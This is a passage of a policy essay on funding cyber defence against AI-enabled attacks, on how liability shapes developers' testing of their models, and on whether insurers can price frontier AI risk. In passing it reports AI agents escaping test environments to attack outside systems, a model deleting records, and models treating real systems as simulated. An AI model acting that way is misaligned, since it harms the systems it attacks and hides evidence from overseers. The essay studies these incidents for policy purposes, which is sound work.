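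In late August, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which more than 100 companies supported, according to *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026). The letter asks governments to fund essential services that can't afford to act, and frontier developers to provide "significant funding" and practical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published a week later, pledges $1 billion.

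| Proposal or programme | Amount | Who would benefit | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF matching credits | $500 million, once | Projects securing critical or widely used systems | Federal government, with matching contributions |
| Operation Patchlight | $2.4 billion over three years, plus at least $1 billion a year in AI services | Open-source projects, toolmakers and infrastructure operators | Government, philanthropy and industry |
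| CSIS strategy | No figure | Open-source projects, smaller businesses and utilities | Congress and private companies |
| Open letter | No figure | Essential services first | Governments and AI companies |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Utilities, state and local government, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source projects | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's open-source credits | $35 million | Open-source security work | Anthropic |
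| UPGRADE | More than $40 million | Hospitals | Federal government |

The dollar amounts in different rows aren't necessarily comparable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) explains that OpenAI's $1 billion is credit for its own products. The company aims for recipients to use it within six months. Brundage points out that a billion dollars' worth of AI services costs a developer much less than that to provide, because developers sell usage at a profit.

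### What the federal government has done

In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump asked developers to let federal agencies test new models for 30 days before release. The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators work together to find, verify and repair flaws. Participation is voluntary. CISA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre help coordinate the work.

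Coordination of this kind can stop ten companies from reporting the same flaw to one volunteer, but a water plant with no security staff would still need help installing the patch. The CSIS strategy supports the order but still asks Congress to fund help for utilities and other vulnerable groups.

CISA would be a natural source of help, but Ji and Lohn write that the federal government has cut the agency's resources and given some of its authority to other bodies. They argue that AI companies have taken on work the government should lead. Private companies can write patches, but they have less reason than a government to help a town restore its water supply after an attack.

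CISA can still set deadlines for other federal agencies. On November 9, it added a newly exploited flaw in the remote-access program OpenSSH to its list and gave the agencies three days to install the fix. A city water company could follow the same advice, but it doesn't have to meet the deadline and gets no extra staff to do so. Through November 2026, the federal response seems to have relied more on coordination and deadlines than on grants to the weakest defenders.

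### General taxation or a levy on developers

General taxation suits work that protects almost everyone. It can pay for defence against foreign governments and criminals who use free models, and it doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. Many of the software flaws that models find are also older than the models. Kertai and Castro cite a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos discovered in the operating system OpenBSD.

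The obvious objection is that taxpayers would pay for risks that developers create. In CPO Magazine's *OpenAI*, Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, describes the open letter as "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution". He wants the companies that signed the letter to contribute substantial money of their own.

McFarlane's objection is partly right. Anthropic didn't put the flaw in OpenBSD, but a developer that makes old flaws easy to find makes leaving them unrepaired more dangerous. In principle, developers should pay for this increase in danger and taxpayers for the rest. Nobody can measure the two shares precisely, because the danger also comes from criminals, foreign developers and decades of careless programming.

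A levy could make developers pay a rough share of the cost without a lawsuit over each attack, but none of the proposals in the table includes one. Congress could charge frontier developers a percentage of their American revenue and spend the money on defenders. Patchlight's direct funding averages $800 million a year, which a 1% levy would cover if the companies' combined American revenue were $80 billion. The federal Superfund programme is a precedent. It taxes oil and chemical companies and helps clean up polluted sites where no solvent polluter can be found.

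A levy on revenue wouldn't make internal evaluations safer. A developer that isolated its hacking tests would pay the same rate as one that left them connected to the internet, so the levy would have to supplement liability rather than replace it.

It would also miss some of the developers that make public support necessary. A foreign company that sold its services in the United States could be made to pay, but one that gave its model away would have no revenue to tax. American developers would then help pay for defence against a competitor's free model. This is a good argument for a low rate, with general taxation covering the rest.

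### Voluntary credits

Companies can give defenders credits without waiting for Congress. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access to Daybreak and technical help. Participating teams developed patches and confirmed that they worked while the water systems kept running.

But the developer decides who gets credits and when they end. OpenAI made its billion-dollar pledge while facing scrutiny over the Hugging Face breach, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) noted, and its reasons for generosity may not last. After six months, a utility that builds its security work around Daybreak might have to start paying or rebuild that work around something else.

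Credits also don't provide the hours of human work that are now in short supply. A project with two volunteers could use free access to produce more reports than the volunteers could read. OpenAI's pledge partly addresses this by including training and technical support, though the company hasn't said how many defenders are in the first group of its pilot with a public-sector security network.

If government pays for the credits, public money goes back to the developers. Matching doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a developer's "match" might cost it nothing. Suppose the government spends $500 million and developers match it, so that defenders receive AI services with a list price of $1 billion. If providing those services costs developers, hypothetically, 40% of the list price, they spend $400 million and make a profit of $100 million. Kertai and Castro don't specify who would provide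 the matching contribution.

Paying a developer isn't wrong in itself, since governments buy vaccines from profitable companies. But the government should negotiate a price close to the cost of providing the service. It should also let defenders spend the money on whichever model works best, including a free one running on their own machines, or on an engineer if they lack one.

Jake Williams, who teaches at the security firm IANS Research, raises a more general conflict of interest. He told CPO Magazine that the AI companies behind the letter had recently failed to contain their own agents, and that they benefit if people see AI-powered break-ins as inevitable. Public support for defenders, such as grants to hospitals, shouldn't excuse those failures or justify careless tests that break into the defenders' systems.

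### Duties on defenders and software makers

Government could require defenders to protect themselves instead of subsidising them. Surnow notes that American law already tends to hold the attacked organisation responsible. After a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a medical payments company, government bodies sued it for failing to protect people's data. A duty of this kind costs taxpayers little and gives responsibility for protecting a network to the organisation that knows it.

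Regulatory pressure alone works well for a large bank, which can hire more people to comply. A small hospital without the money might have to break the rule or cut a medical service to pay for compliance. CSIS expects upgrading local utilities to take expertise, funding and pressure, which is more realistic than relying on pressure alone.

Surnow also thinks it unfair to punish an organisation that took reasonable care when its software supplier was at fault. She suggests that government could make suppliers liable for insecure products, as car makers are for unsafe vehicles. The law should exempt volunteers who give their code away. Unlike commercial suppliers, they can't spread the cost of better security over customers, and some would probably stop maintaining their code if they were liable.

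Public aid could lead defenders to do less themselves. If a hospital group spends $200,000 a year on security and receives a grant of $150,000, it could cut its own spending by the same amount and be no safer. Government could reduce this moral hazard by sending engineers instead of cash and by requiring recipients to take basic precautions first. McFarlane's list of basic precautions includes keeping backups, taking industrial controllers off the public internet and making someone responsible for security.

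This concern is greater for a rich hospital group than for a small hospital with no security budget to cut. It barely applies to most users of an open-source library, since they pay nothing towards its security now. The few large companies that do pay might stop once the government started paying, so it makes sense to make part of any grant conditional on their continuing to contribute.

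## Does liability lead developers to test more or to look less?

Juries, insurers and certifiers rely heavily on tests that developers run on their own models, and liability affects how willing developers are to test. A developer that finds a danger early can fix it and avoid paying for the harm. But if it doesn't fix the danger, the test result becomes evidence that it knew about it.

### When a developer would rather not know

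Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is considering a $2 million evaluation of a model it is about to release. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, which the evaluation would certainly reveal. If the developer releases the model with the flaw, outsiders will suffer $100 million in harm, and the developer will have to pay for all of it, plus $60 million in punitive damages if it knew about the flaw. The release is so profitable that the developer will release the model even if it finds the flaw, and a fix, if one exists, costs nothing.

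Without the evaluation, the developer's expected cost is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. With it, the developer pays $2 million for the test and has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, which will cost it $160 million if it can't fix it. Its decision depends on the chance of a fix (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Chance of a fix | Expected harm the test prevents | Developer's expected cost with the test | Without the test | Does it test? |
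|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 13.2 | 10 | No |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 8 | 5.2 | 10 | Yes |

In the first row, the test would prevent $3 million of harm for $2 million, yet the developer skips it. Without punitive damages, the developer would test whenever the chance of a fix was above 20%, which is also when the test's benefit to the public exceeds its cost. Without any liability, it would never pay for the test just to protect outsiders.

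Liability should therefore encourage developers to test for problems they know how to fix, such as an open internet connection in a test environment. It may discourage them from testing for flaws that nobody can reliably fix, such as a model's tendency to treat real systems as simulated.

Developers have even less incentive to look for harm that has already happened, because finding it can't undo it. When Anthropic searched its old test runs, it could learn how to prevent the next incident, but it could also find people who might sue it, including some who hadn't noticed the intrusion.

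### Risks that only the developer can investigate

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. Companies that sell dangerous products already have commercial reasons not to investigate, since bad news harms their reputation. Lawsuits give them another, because test records can help victims prove both that the product injured them and that the company knew it might.

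He expects the problem to be worse in AI. Regulators can demand tests or disclosure from makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods, but he sees no comparable regime for AI developers (Illinois's compulsory audits are a partial exception). AI developers also have much of the expertise, so if they don't investigate whether a model could evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon, few outsiders can.

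But a test record can also help the developer. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI cited "thorough testing" of GPT-4o, including tests related to users' mental health, as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. Skipping tests can also give plaintiffs evidence against a developer. The Raines allege that OpenAI shortened its testing, and Ramakrishnan lists six other suits over suicides or homicides with similar allegations. One of them alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

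A developer therefore can't protect itself in court just by not testing. This weakens Ramakrishnan's argument as it applies to familiar tests that a jury would expect, but not as it applies to new kinds of test, because a victim is unlikely to find out that nobody ran one.

Ramakrishnan thinks replacing negligence with strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, because victims could still use evidence of carelessness to win punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish those awards, but he thinks it shouldn't, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

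He thinks strict liability is worse in one respect. Under it, a victim who can trace the harm to the model has almost won, so a developer has more to lose from evidence of that link. His example is a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and offering the model only through its own service, which can record what people do with it. If the weights are published, victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove that the attacker used the model. This gives the developer a reason to publish under either rule, even though publishing is riskier. The chance that a jury might find that choice careless counts against publishing only under negligence.

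Negligence is also worse in another respect, because finding a flaw can make the developer lose a case it would otherwise have won. In the worked example, suppose a jury would find the developer careless only 40% of the time if it hadn't tested, but always if it had released a model it knew was flawed. The developer's expected cost without the test falls to $4 million, so it tests only if the chance of a fix is above 87.5%. Under strict liability, it would pay the $100 million whether it had tested or not, so the threshold would stay at 50%. Negligence is therefore probably the worse rule for encouraging tests that developers aren't yet expected to run.

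### How juries treat companies that knew

All of this depends on how much more a company pays if it knew about the risk. The car industry's experience suggests it can be a lot more. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, describes a 1973 analysis for General Motors that valued each life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. One jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages after hearing about the analysis in a case over a driver who had burned to death. Jurors repeatedly told a reporter, "They knew." In 1999, another jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages over burns to six people. An appeals court overturned the first verdict, and the trial judge greatly reduced the second.

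Viscusi ran an experiment to find out whether analysing a risk makes juries harsher. Each of 489 people eligible for jury service read one version of an invented case. A car maker could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system, but it had chosen not to. Courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. The participants read standard instructions on punitive damages and then decided whether to award any, and how much. Another 206 people took part in a follow-up, which supplied the last two rows of this table:

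| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the government then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

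The company that valued lives most highly paid the most. Viscusi suggests that participants treated its figure as a minimum that their award had to exceed. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result shouldn't surprise anyone after the Ford Pinto controversy, in which Ford rejected an $11 safety change based on a similar analysis.

With the $800,000 compensation added to the median awards, the company that did no analysis would pay $1.8 million and the one that used the government's figure would pay $10.8 million, six times as much. If a jury made the developer in the worked example pay six times as much because the developer knew about the flaw, the developer would run the test only if the chance of a fix was above about 87%.

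But in every version the company left the danger in place, so the experiments suggest how juries might treat a developer that finds a flaw and releases the model anyway, but not one that finds a flaw and fixes it. The participants also answered a survey instead of deliberating as a jury. Jurors may find an AI evaluation less offensive, because it usually measures what a model can do without putting a price on anyone's life. The last row suggests that a company that can point to earlier improvements may pay no more than one that never looked.

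### What happened when states protected environmental audits

Companies often audit their own plants for breaches of pollution rules, and many fear that regulators will use the findings against them. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) point out that the law has to give companies reasons both to look for violations and to correct them, and they argue that the conventional remedies don't provide both.

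In 1993, American states began passing laws to encourage audits. Some states grant a privilege that keeps audit documents out of legal proceedings. Others grant immunity from penalties for violations that a company finds and reports itself, and many do both.

*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) studied toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003. It compared states as their laws changed and estimated that audit privilege cut emissions by 15.7% or 8.1%, depending on the statistical model, while complete immunity raised them by 11.7% or 4.5%. Partial reductions in penalties also seemed to lower emissions, most clearly when only small businesses qualified. Guerrero and Innes argue that privilege encourages audits, whereas complete immunity removes so much of the penalty that companies take less care to avoid violations.

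*Fostering Regulatory Compliance* (Khanna and Widyawati, 2011) casts doubt on part of this explanation. It used data on which S&P 500 companies audited themselves and found that neither kind of law had a statistically significant effect on whether they did. Facilities that audited were more likely to comply with the Clean Air Act, but privilege laws were associated with worse compliance.

The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A privilege might encourage audits at small companies but not at large ones, which often have other reasons to audit. Frontier developers are more like the large companies, so I doubt a privilege would make them test much more.

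Khanna and Widyawati also found that companies facing a greater threat of liability for polluted Superfund sites were more likely to audit. Superfund liability doesn't depend on fault, so a company can't avoid it by staying ignorant. This fits the worked example, in which the developer has more reason to test if it must pay whether or not it knew.

Even when companies disclose violations, they may disclose mostly trivial ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers reduced penalties to companies that report themselves. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90% of the violations companies disclosed under this policy from 1994 to 1999 concerned reporting and record-keeping. A similar policy for AI could lead developers to report many paperwork violations but few serious incidents, such as escaped agents.

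### Confidential reports in aviation and medicine

In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier, but no warning reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a programme to collect such reports in 1975. Many pilots didn't trust it, because the agency could also suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the following year.

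NASA removes identifying details before it shares an aviation safety report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than a million reports, which shows that people will describe their own mistakes when it is safe to do so. It is harder to tell how many crashes the reports have prevented. Confidentiality also does little harm to victims here, because most of the reports concern near misses in which nobody was hurt.

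Medical errors usually have a victim. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send confidential reports about errors to approved safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't obtain these reports. Patients can still obtain their own medical records, so the law protects the hospital's analysis of a mistake but not the basic facts.

From 2001, the University of Michigan's health system told patients about errors and offered compensation when it was at fault. New lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. Malpractice claims may also have been falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but openness doesn't seem to have caused a large increase in lawsuits.

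### Did developers look less after July 2026?

So far, there is little sign that the threat of liability has stopped developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed theirs, and Anthropic later published one that its first search had missed.

Anthropic suspended its external cyber evaluations after the incidents and later resumed them. This is weak evidence that liability reduces testing, because containment had just failed and the company needed time to improve it. A careful developer with no fear of lawsuits might have done the same. Still, outside testers couldn't look for new hacking abilities during the suspension. It would be more worrying if Anthropic had resumed only the tests least likely to find anything embarrassing, but nothing public suggests that it did.

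Developers don't publish the tests they considered and rejected, so a quiet decline in testing would be hard to detect. They also made their disclosures in unusual circumstances, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public and OpenAI therefore had little prospect of keeping the incident secret. A developer that discovers an intrusion nobody else knows about can stay silent much more easily.

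Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would attract more scrutiny than companies that cooperate less. The Federal Trade Commission sent its October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that had published the most about their incidents. Those two may also have had the most serious incidents, so the demands don't prove that the commission punished openness. But another developer could easily conclude that saying less is safer.

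### Compulsory tests and penalties for not testing

Present reporting laws mostly apply only after serious harm has occurred. A legislature might also require developers to report any serious danger that a risk assessment reveals, but Arnold and Llerena point out that such a duty can backfire. If the law doesn't set minimum requirements for the assessment, a developer can avoid having anything to report by skipping the assessment or doing it badly.

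They would therefore combine reporting with minimum requirements. In the worked example, the developer would have to run the $2 million test however unlikely a fix was. Victims lose nothing under this rule, and they gain a record to ask for if they sue. But a developer can run a required test half-heartedly, and a list of required tests won't include one that nobody has thought of yet. Reports at regular intervals, which Arnold and Llerena also recommend, would at least reduce the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release.

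A legislature could also make it more expensive not to look. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that wrongfully injures someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. His proposal covers incidents that have already happened, but a legislature could extend it to dangers that a test would have revealed. If the developer in the worked example had to pay $160 million whether it knew about the flaw or had failed to test for it, its expected cost without the test would rise to $16 million. It would then test whenever the chance of a fix was above 12.5%. Some of those tests wouldn't be worth their cost, but that is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of removing the financial advantage of not knowing.

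This rule would help victims only after they won a lawsuit, so it does nothing about an intrusion that nobody notices. Victims might also struggle to show which test a reasonable developer would have run. Another of Ramakrishnan's proposals avoids this difficulty by imposing extra damages on a developer that didn't hire competent, independent investigators. It is much easier to prove that a developer hired no investigators than that it should have invented a test. After a catastrophe, the developer's directors could be personally liable for the same failure.

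Ramakrishnan doubts that penalties can fully overcome the disadvantages developers face when they investigate risks. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and must give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do it properly.

### Keeping reports confidential

Arnold and Llerena propose letting developers anonymise and combine their reports, so that government could learn about a problem without punishing the company that found it. Anonymity is harder to preserve in AI than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. For example, anyone reading an anonymous report about 700 agents attacking a model-sharing platform would know which company's agents they were.

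Confidential reporting could leave victims unaware that they were harmed. If Anthropic had been able to satisfy the law with a confidential report to an agency, the organisations that hadn't noticed their intruders might never have found out. The law should therefore require a developer to notify anyone it knows it has harmed, even if the rest of its report stays confidential. It could also follow aviation by protecting reports of near misses but not of actual harm.

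### A limited privilege for findings

A privilege would go further by keeping some findings out of court. Viscusi proposes one for companies that analyse risks using the federal government's methods and value of life. If the analysis showed that a safety feature wasn't worth its cost, the company could use it in its defence, but victims couldn't introduce it themselves. If the analysis showed that the feature was worth its cost and the company still left it out, the privilege wouldn't apply.

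The proposal suits cars better than AI models. Engineers can use data from decades of crashes to estimate how many people a fuel tank will kill, but nobody has comparable data on how often a new model will attack a power grid. A developer could choose a low estimate, conclude that a safeguard wasn't worth its cost and withhold the analysis from victims.

A privilege would hurt victims most when a developer had warning of a danger and didn't act. If a privilege had covered OpenAI's records from May 2026, Hugging Face might have had trouble proving that OpenAI had any warning. A safer privilege would resemble the one in medicine. It would protect an investigator's opinions about what went wrong, but victims could still obtain the test logs, the results and the dates on which managers learned of them. State environmental laws have another useful limit, which is that a company typically loses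 the privilege if it doesn't work diligently to correct the violation.

Any privilege that reduces punitive damages also weakens deterrence, their main purpose. If the release in the worked example were worth only $130 million, a developer that knew it couldn't fix the flaw would cancel the release to avoid paying $160 million. With a privilege that removed the $60 million in punitive damages, the developer would release the model and pay $100 million. The privilege would make the developer more willing to look for the flaw, but also more willing to release the model after finding it.

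### Credit for prompt disclosure

The law could instead reward developers that disclose and correct a problem. Under its policy, the EPA can reduce a company's penalty if the company reports a violation within 21 days of discovering it, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent it from happening again. The company doesn't qualify if someone else found the violation first, or if the violation seriously endangers people or the environment. An AI version could reduce fines and punitive damages but not compensation, so victims would lose only the chance of an award above their actual loss.

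Anthropic would probably have met the deadline for its first three incidents, since it published them within a week of finding them. But its July account left out that a model had deleted records, so the credit should depend on the developer correcting its account when it learns more. OpenAI disclosed its incident a day after it recognised the agents as its own, but it wouldn't qualify under the EPA's conditions, because Hugging Face had already found the attack. That result seems right, because the conditions reward developers that monitor their tests well enough to notice a problem before the victim does.

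A developer that discloses a flaw but can't fix it wouldn't qualify either. The credit would therefore do little to encourage tests for the dangers developers least want to find, which are the tests it is most important for the law to require.

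## Can insurers price frontier AI risk and make developers safer?

An insurer can make a developer safer by charging it less when it takes more care, or by refusing to cover it until it does. Either way, the insurer has to know which precautions work and whether the developer has taken them. Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, expect insurers to fail at this because they have already failed at it in cyber insurance.

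### What went wrong in cyber insurance

In 2002, California passed a law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of those people sued, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. By 2015, a company that suffered a breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people.

The federal government hoped this new market would improve security. Insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) that it did little to make computer systems safer.

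Insurers lacked data because companies rarely had to report cyberattacks other than thefts of personal data. Insurers' own claims files also had gaps. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the lawyers insurers send to manage an incident sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, in case a plaintiff obtains the record.

Most insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and forget the old accounts that didn't have it. A technical inspection might catch this, but an insurer that required one could lose the customer to a less demanding rival. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security saved little on premiums.

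Attackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far beyond insurers' predictions, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat this history and to help developers avoid lawsuits more than accidents. They want government to require reports, audits and tests in advance instead. They admit regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require, but regulators can at least compel companies to report incidents. Congress didn't require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, a delay Schwarcz and Wolff blame on the hope that insurers would collect the data.

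### Does the argument carry over to a handful of developers?

The shortage of data is worse for frontier AI. Even if every developer reported every incident, an insurer would have about five customers and no catastrophe to study. Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk starts without loss data. He adds that an AI insurer can cheaply attack a working model to see how it behaves, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

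Developers also keep extensive records that insurers could use to estimate how often models leave their test environments, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests. Insurers couldn't use these records to estimate how often an escape would shut down a power grid, so they will probably learn to price ordinary evaluation accidents long before catastrophes.

The complaint about questionnaires is much weaker for frontier developers because their policies are so large. If an insurer spent 0.1% of each policy's limit on inspection, it would spend $1,000 on a small business's $1 million policy, too little for much engineering work, but $2 million a year on a developer's $2 billion policy. Insurers told Trout that policies above about $100 million already get far more attention than smaller ones.

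A questionnaire would probably have missed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, because Anthropic thought the machines were isolated. An inspector could have found it by trying to load a web page.

But a rich developer can refuse the inspection by going without insurance. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it has little need for a $50 million policy if buying one means answering uncomfortable questions. Insurers may never inspect such a developer unless the law, investors or customers require it to have insurance.

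An insurer that priced as cyber insurers did could distinguish frontier developers only by size, because they are all in the same industry. Trout thinks even that would help. A developer that trains and sells more would pay more, which would give it some reason to slow down, but no reason to be more careful with each test. Revenue is a particularly poor measure of the risk from internal evaluations, because a developer can run 100,000 hacking tests on a model before earning any revenue from it. The number of test runs with the safeguards off would track the risk better and would be easy to count.

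Insurers may also not know which safeguards to demand. This is a serious problem for model flaws that nobody can reliably fix, but a minor one for isolating a hacking test.

Frontier AI will probably surprise insurers too, as ransomware did. A premium set in January is based on the models that exist then, and a model trained in June may be able to do things no earlier model could. Weil's proposal to reassess the policy when this happens would help, but the insurer would learn about the new abilities at the same time as the developer.

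### When insurance reduces harm anyway

Trout accepts that insurance creates moral hazard, but argues that it can still reduce harm when customers were already taking too little care, provided the insurer prevents more harm than moral hazard adds. He thinks this is most likely with clear liability and the kind of specialised insurer that his narrow mandate would create.

The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Trout doesn't expect the ordinary insurance market alone to make frontier developers more careful, and Schwarcz, in earlier work with the law professor Kenneth Abraham, accepted that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses.

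They disagree more about how far cyber insurance has improved. Trout says insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025 that many insurers still relied on questionnaires to avoid annoying their clients. The two accounts could describe different insurers.

### Cyber attacks, pandemics, reactors and terrorism

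Trout also examined how insurers had priced four kinds of catastrophe. The last column of this table matters most for the dispute, because an insurer can charge enough in total without rewarding anyone for being careful:

| Cover | What insurers did | Result | Did safer customers pay less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Began with small policies and many exclusions, then expanded | Profitable overall, with unusually high losses in 2020 and 2021 | Total losses can't show this |
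| Pandemic (life insurance) | Modelled epidemics and planned for extra deaths | Came through COVID-19 fairly well | Not relevant |
| Pandemic (business interruption) | Failed to foresee long lockdowns | Heavy losses | No sign of it |
| Nuclear | Pooled their money and inspected each plant | Profitable for decades | Yes |
| Terrorism | Included it free in ordinary policies until 2001 | $32.5 billion in claims from the September 11 attacks | Not before 2001; some pricing by sector since |

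For cyber insurance, Trout relies on loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40–60%. In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry's loss ratio for the year was 32.4%. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers had priced major attacks fairly well. But he also says that a ratio below 40% suggests overcharging, so the figure is weak evidence of accurate pricing.

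He blames the later surge in claims on COVID-19, which sent employees home to work on badly protected computers, and points out that loss ratios have since recovered. Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the pandemic, so COVID-19 probably isn't the whole explanation.

COVID-19 hurt some property insurers because they had never considered that governments might close businesses for months. Others believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed. Terrorism also surprised insurers. After September 11, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

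Nuclear insurance is Trout's best example. Inspectors rate each reactor, and a poor rating adds a surcharge to the premium. The ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and the industry's own safety index, so they seem to measure real differences in safety. In a 1981 study, premiums implied that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operation, while the latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of accident data supported the insurers' estimate.

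This is impressive, but an insurer that added a large margin for uncertainty might have reached the same figure. Reactors also change slowly, and a public regulator was inspecting them too. After inflation, insurers offer little more nuclear cover than they did in 1957, which suggests their confidence is limited.

Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger once they have thought of it, and since July 2026 they can hardly overlook the danger of a model escaping from a test. But Schwarcz and Wolff mainly object that insurers can't tell which companies have a danger under control. Of the four kinds of cover, only nuclear insurance offers good evidence that they can.

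### Boilers, cars and fuel tanks

People who hope insurers will regulate AI often cite the insurance of older technologies. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and explosions became rarer over the following decades. However, boilers also improved, and states began to impose safety rules, so the decline doesn't show how much the insurer contributed.

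Trout's historical examples have the same weakness. American deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Insurers helped by paying for crash ratings and lobbying for airbags, but better roads, seat belts and emergency medicine helped too. Workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers pay for injuries and insurers sent in safety engineers. Those laws would have given employers a reason to prevent injuries even without insurers.

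Studies that follow the same people or businesses over time are more useful. Trout cites one in which American drivers could let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. The drivers who agreed were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer still. He also cites *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), which found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after a state replaced its public clean-up fund with private insurance. This is good evidence for risk-based premiums, though the study compared private insurance with a public fund, not with having no insurance.

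Other studies suggest the opposite. One found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have increased it. Insurers that cover discrimination claims have concentrated on teaching employers how to avoid being sued.

Insurance seems to have worked best where the insurer could measure the dangerous behaviour directly, such as how someone drives. An insurer could similarly check a test environment's internet connection, but it would find it much harder to assess whether a developer had thought of all the tests it should run.

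### What insurers sell at the end of 2026

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers call this silent cover.

Insurers are preparing to withdraw some of this cover. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a press report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

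Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions in January. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three forms:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

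Verisk is considering another exclusion for AI agents. But many insurers that have filed exclusions aren't using them yet. AI Central reported in April that AIG had told the Illinois regulator it had no plans to implement its own, and in November Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is trying to stop the exclusions from spreading. In October, it told insurers that if they imposed the exclusions, it would recommend other companies to its clients. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Marsh represents insurance buyers, so it has an interest in broad cover.

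Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Its subsidiary HSB, originally a boiler insurer, launched a policy for small businesses in March. In January 2027, Cowbell will start selling small and medium-sized businesses a policy that covers AI agents exceeding their authority, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. But some AI policies exclude any "black-box" system that the customer can't explain, and an insurer could argue that this describes every frontier model.

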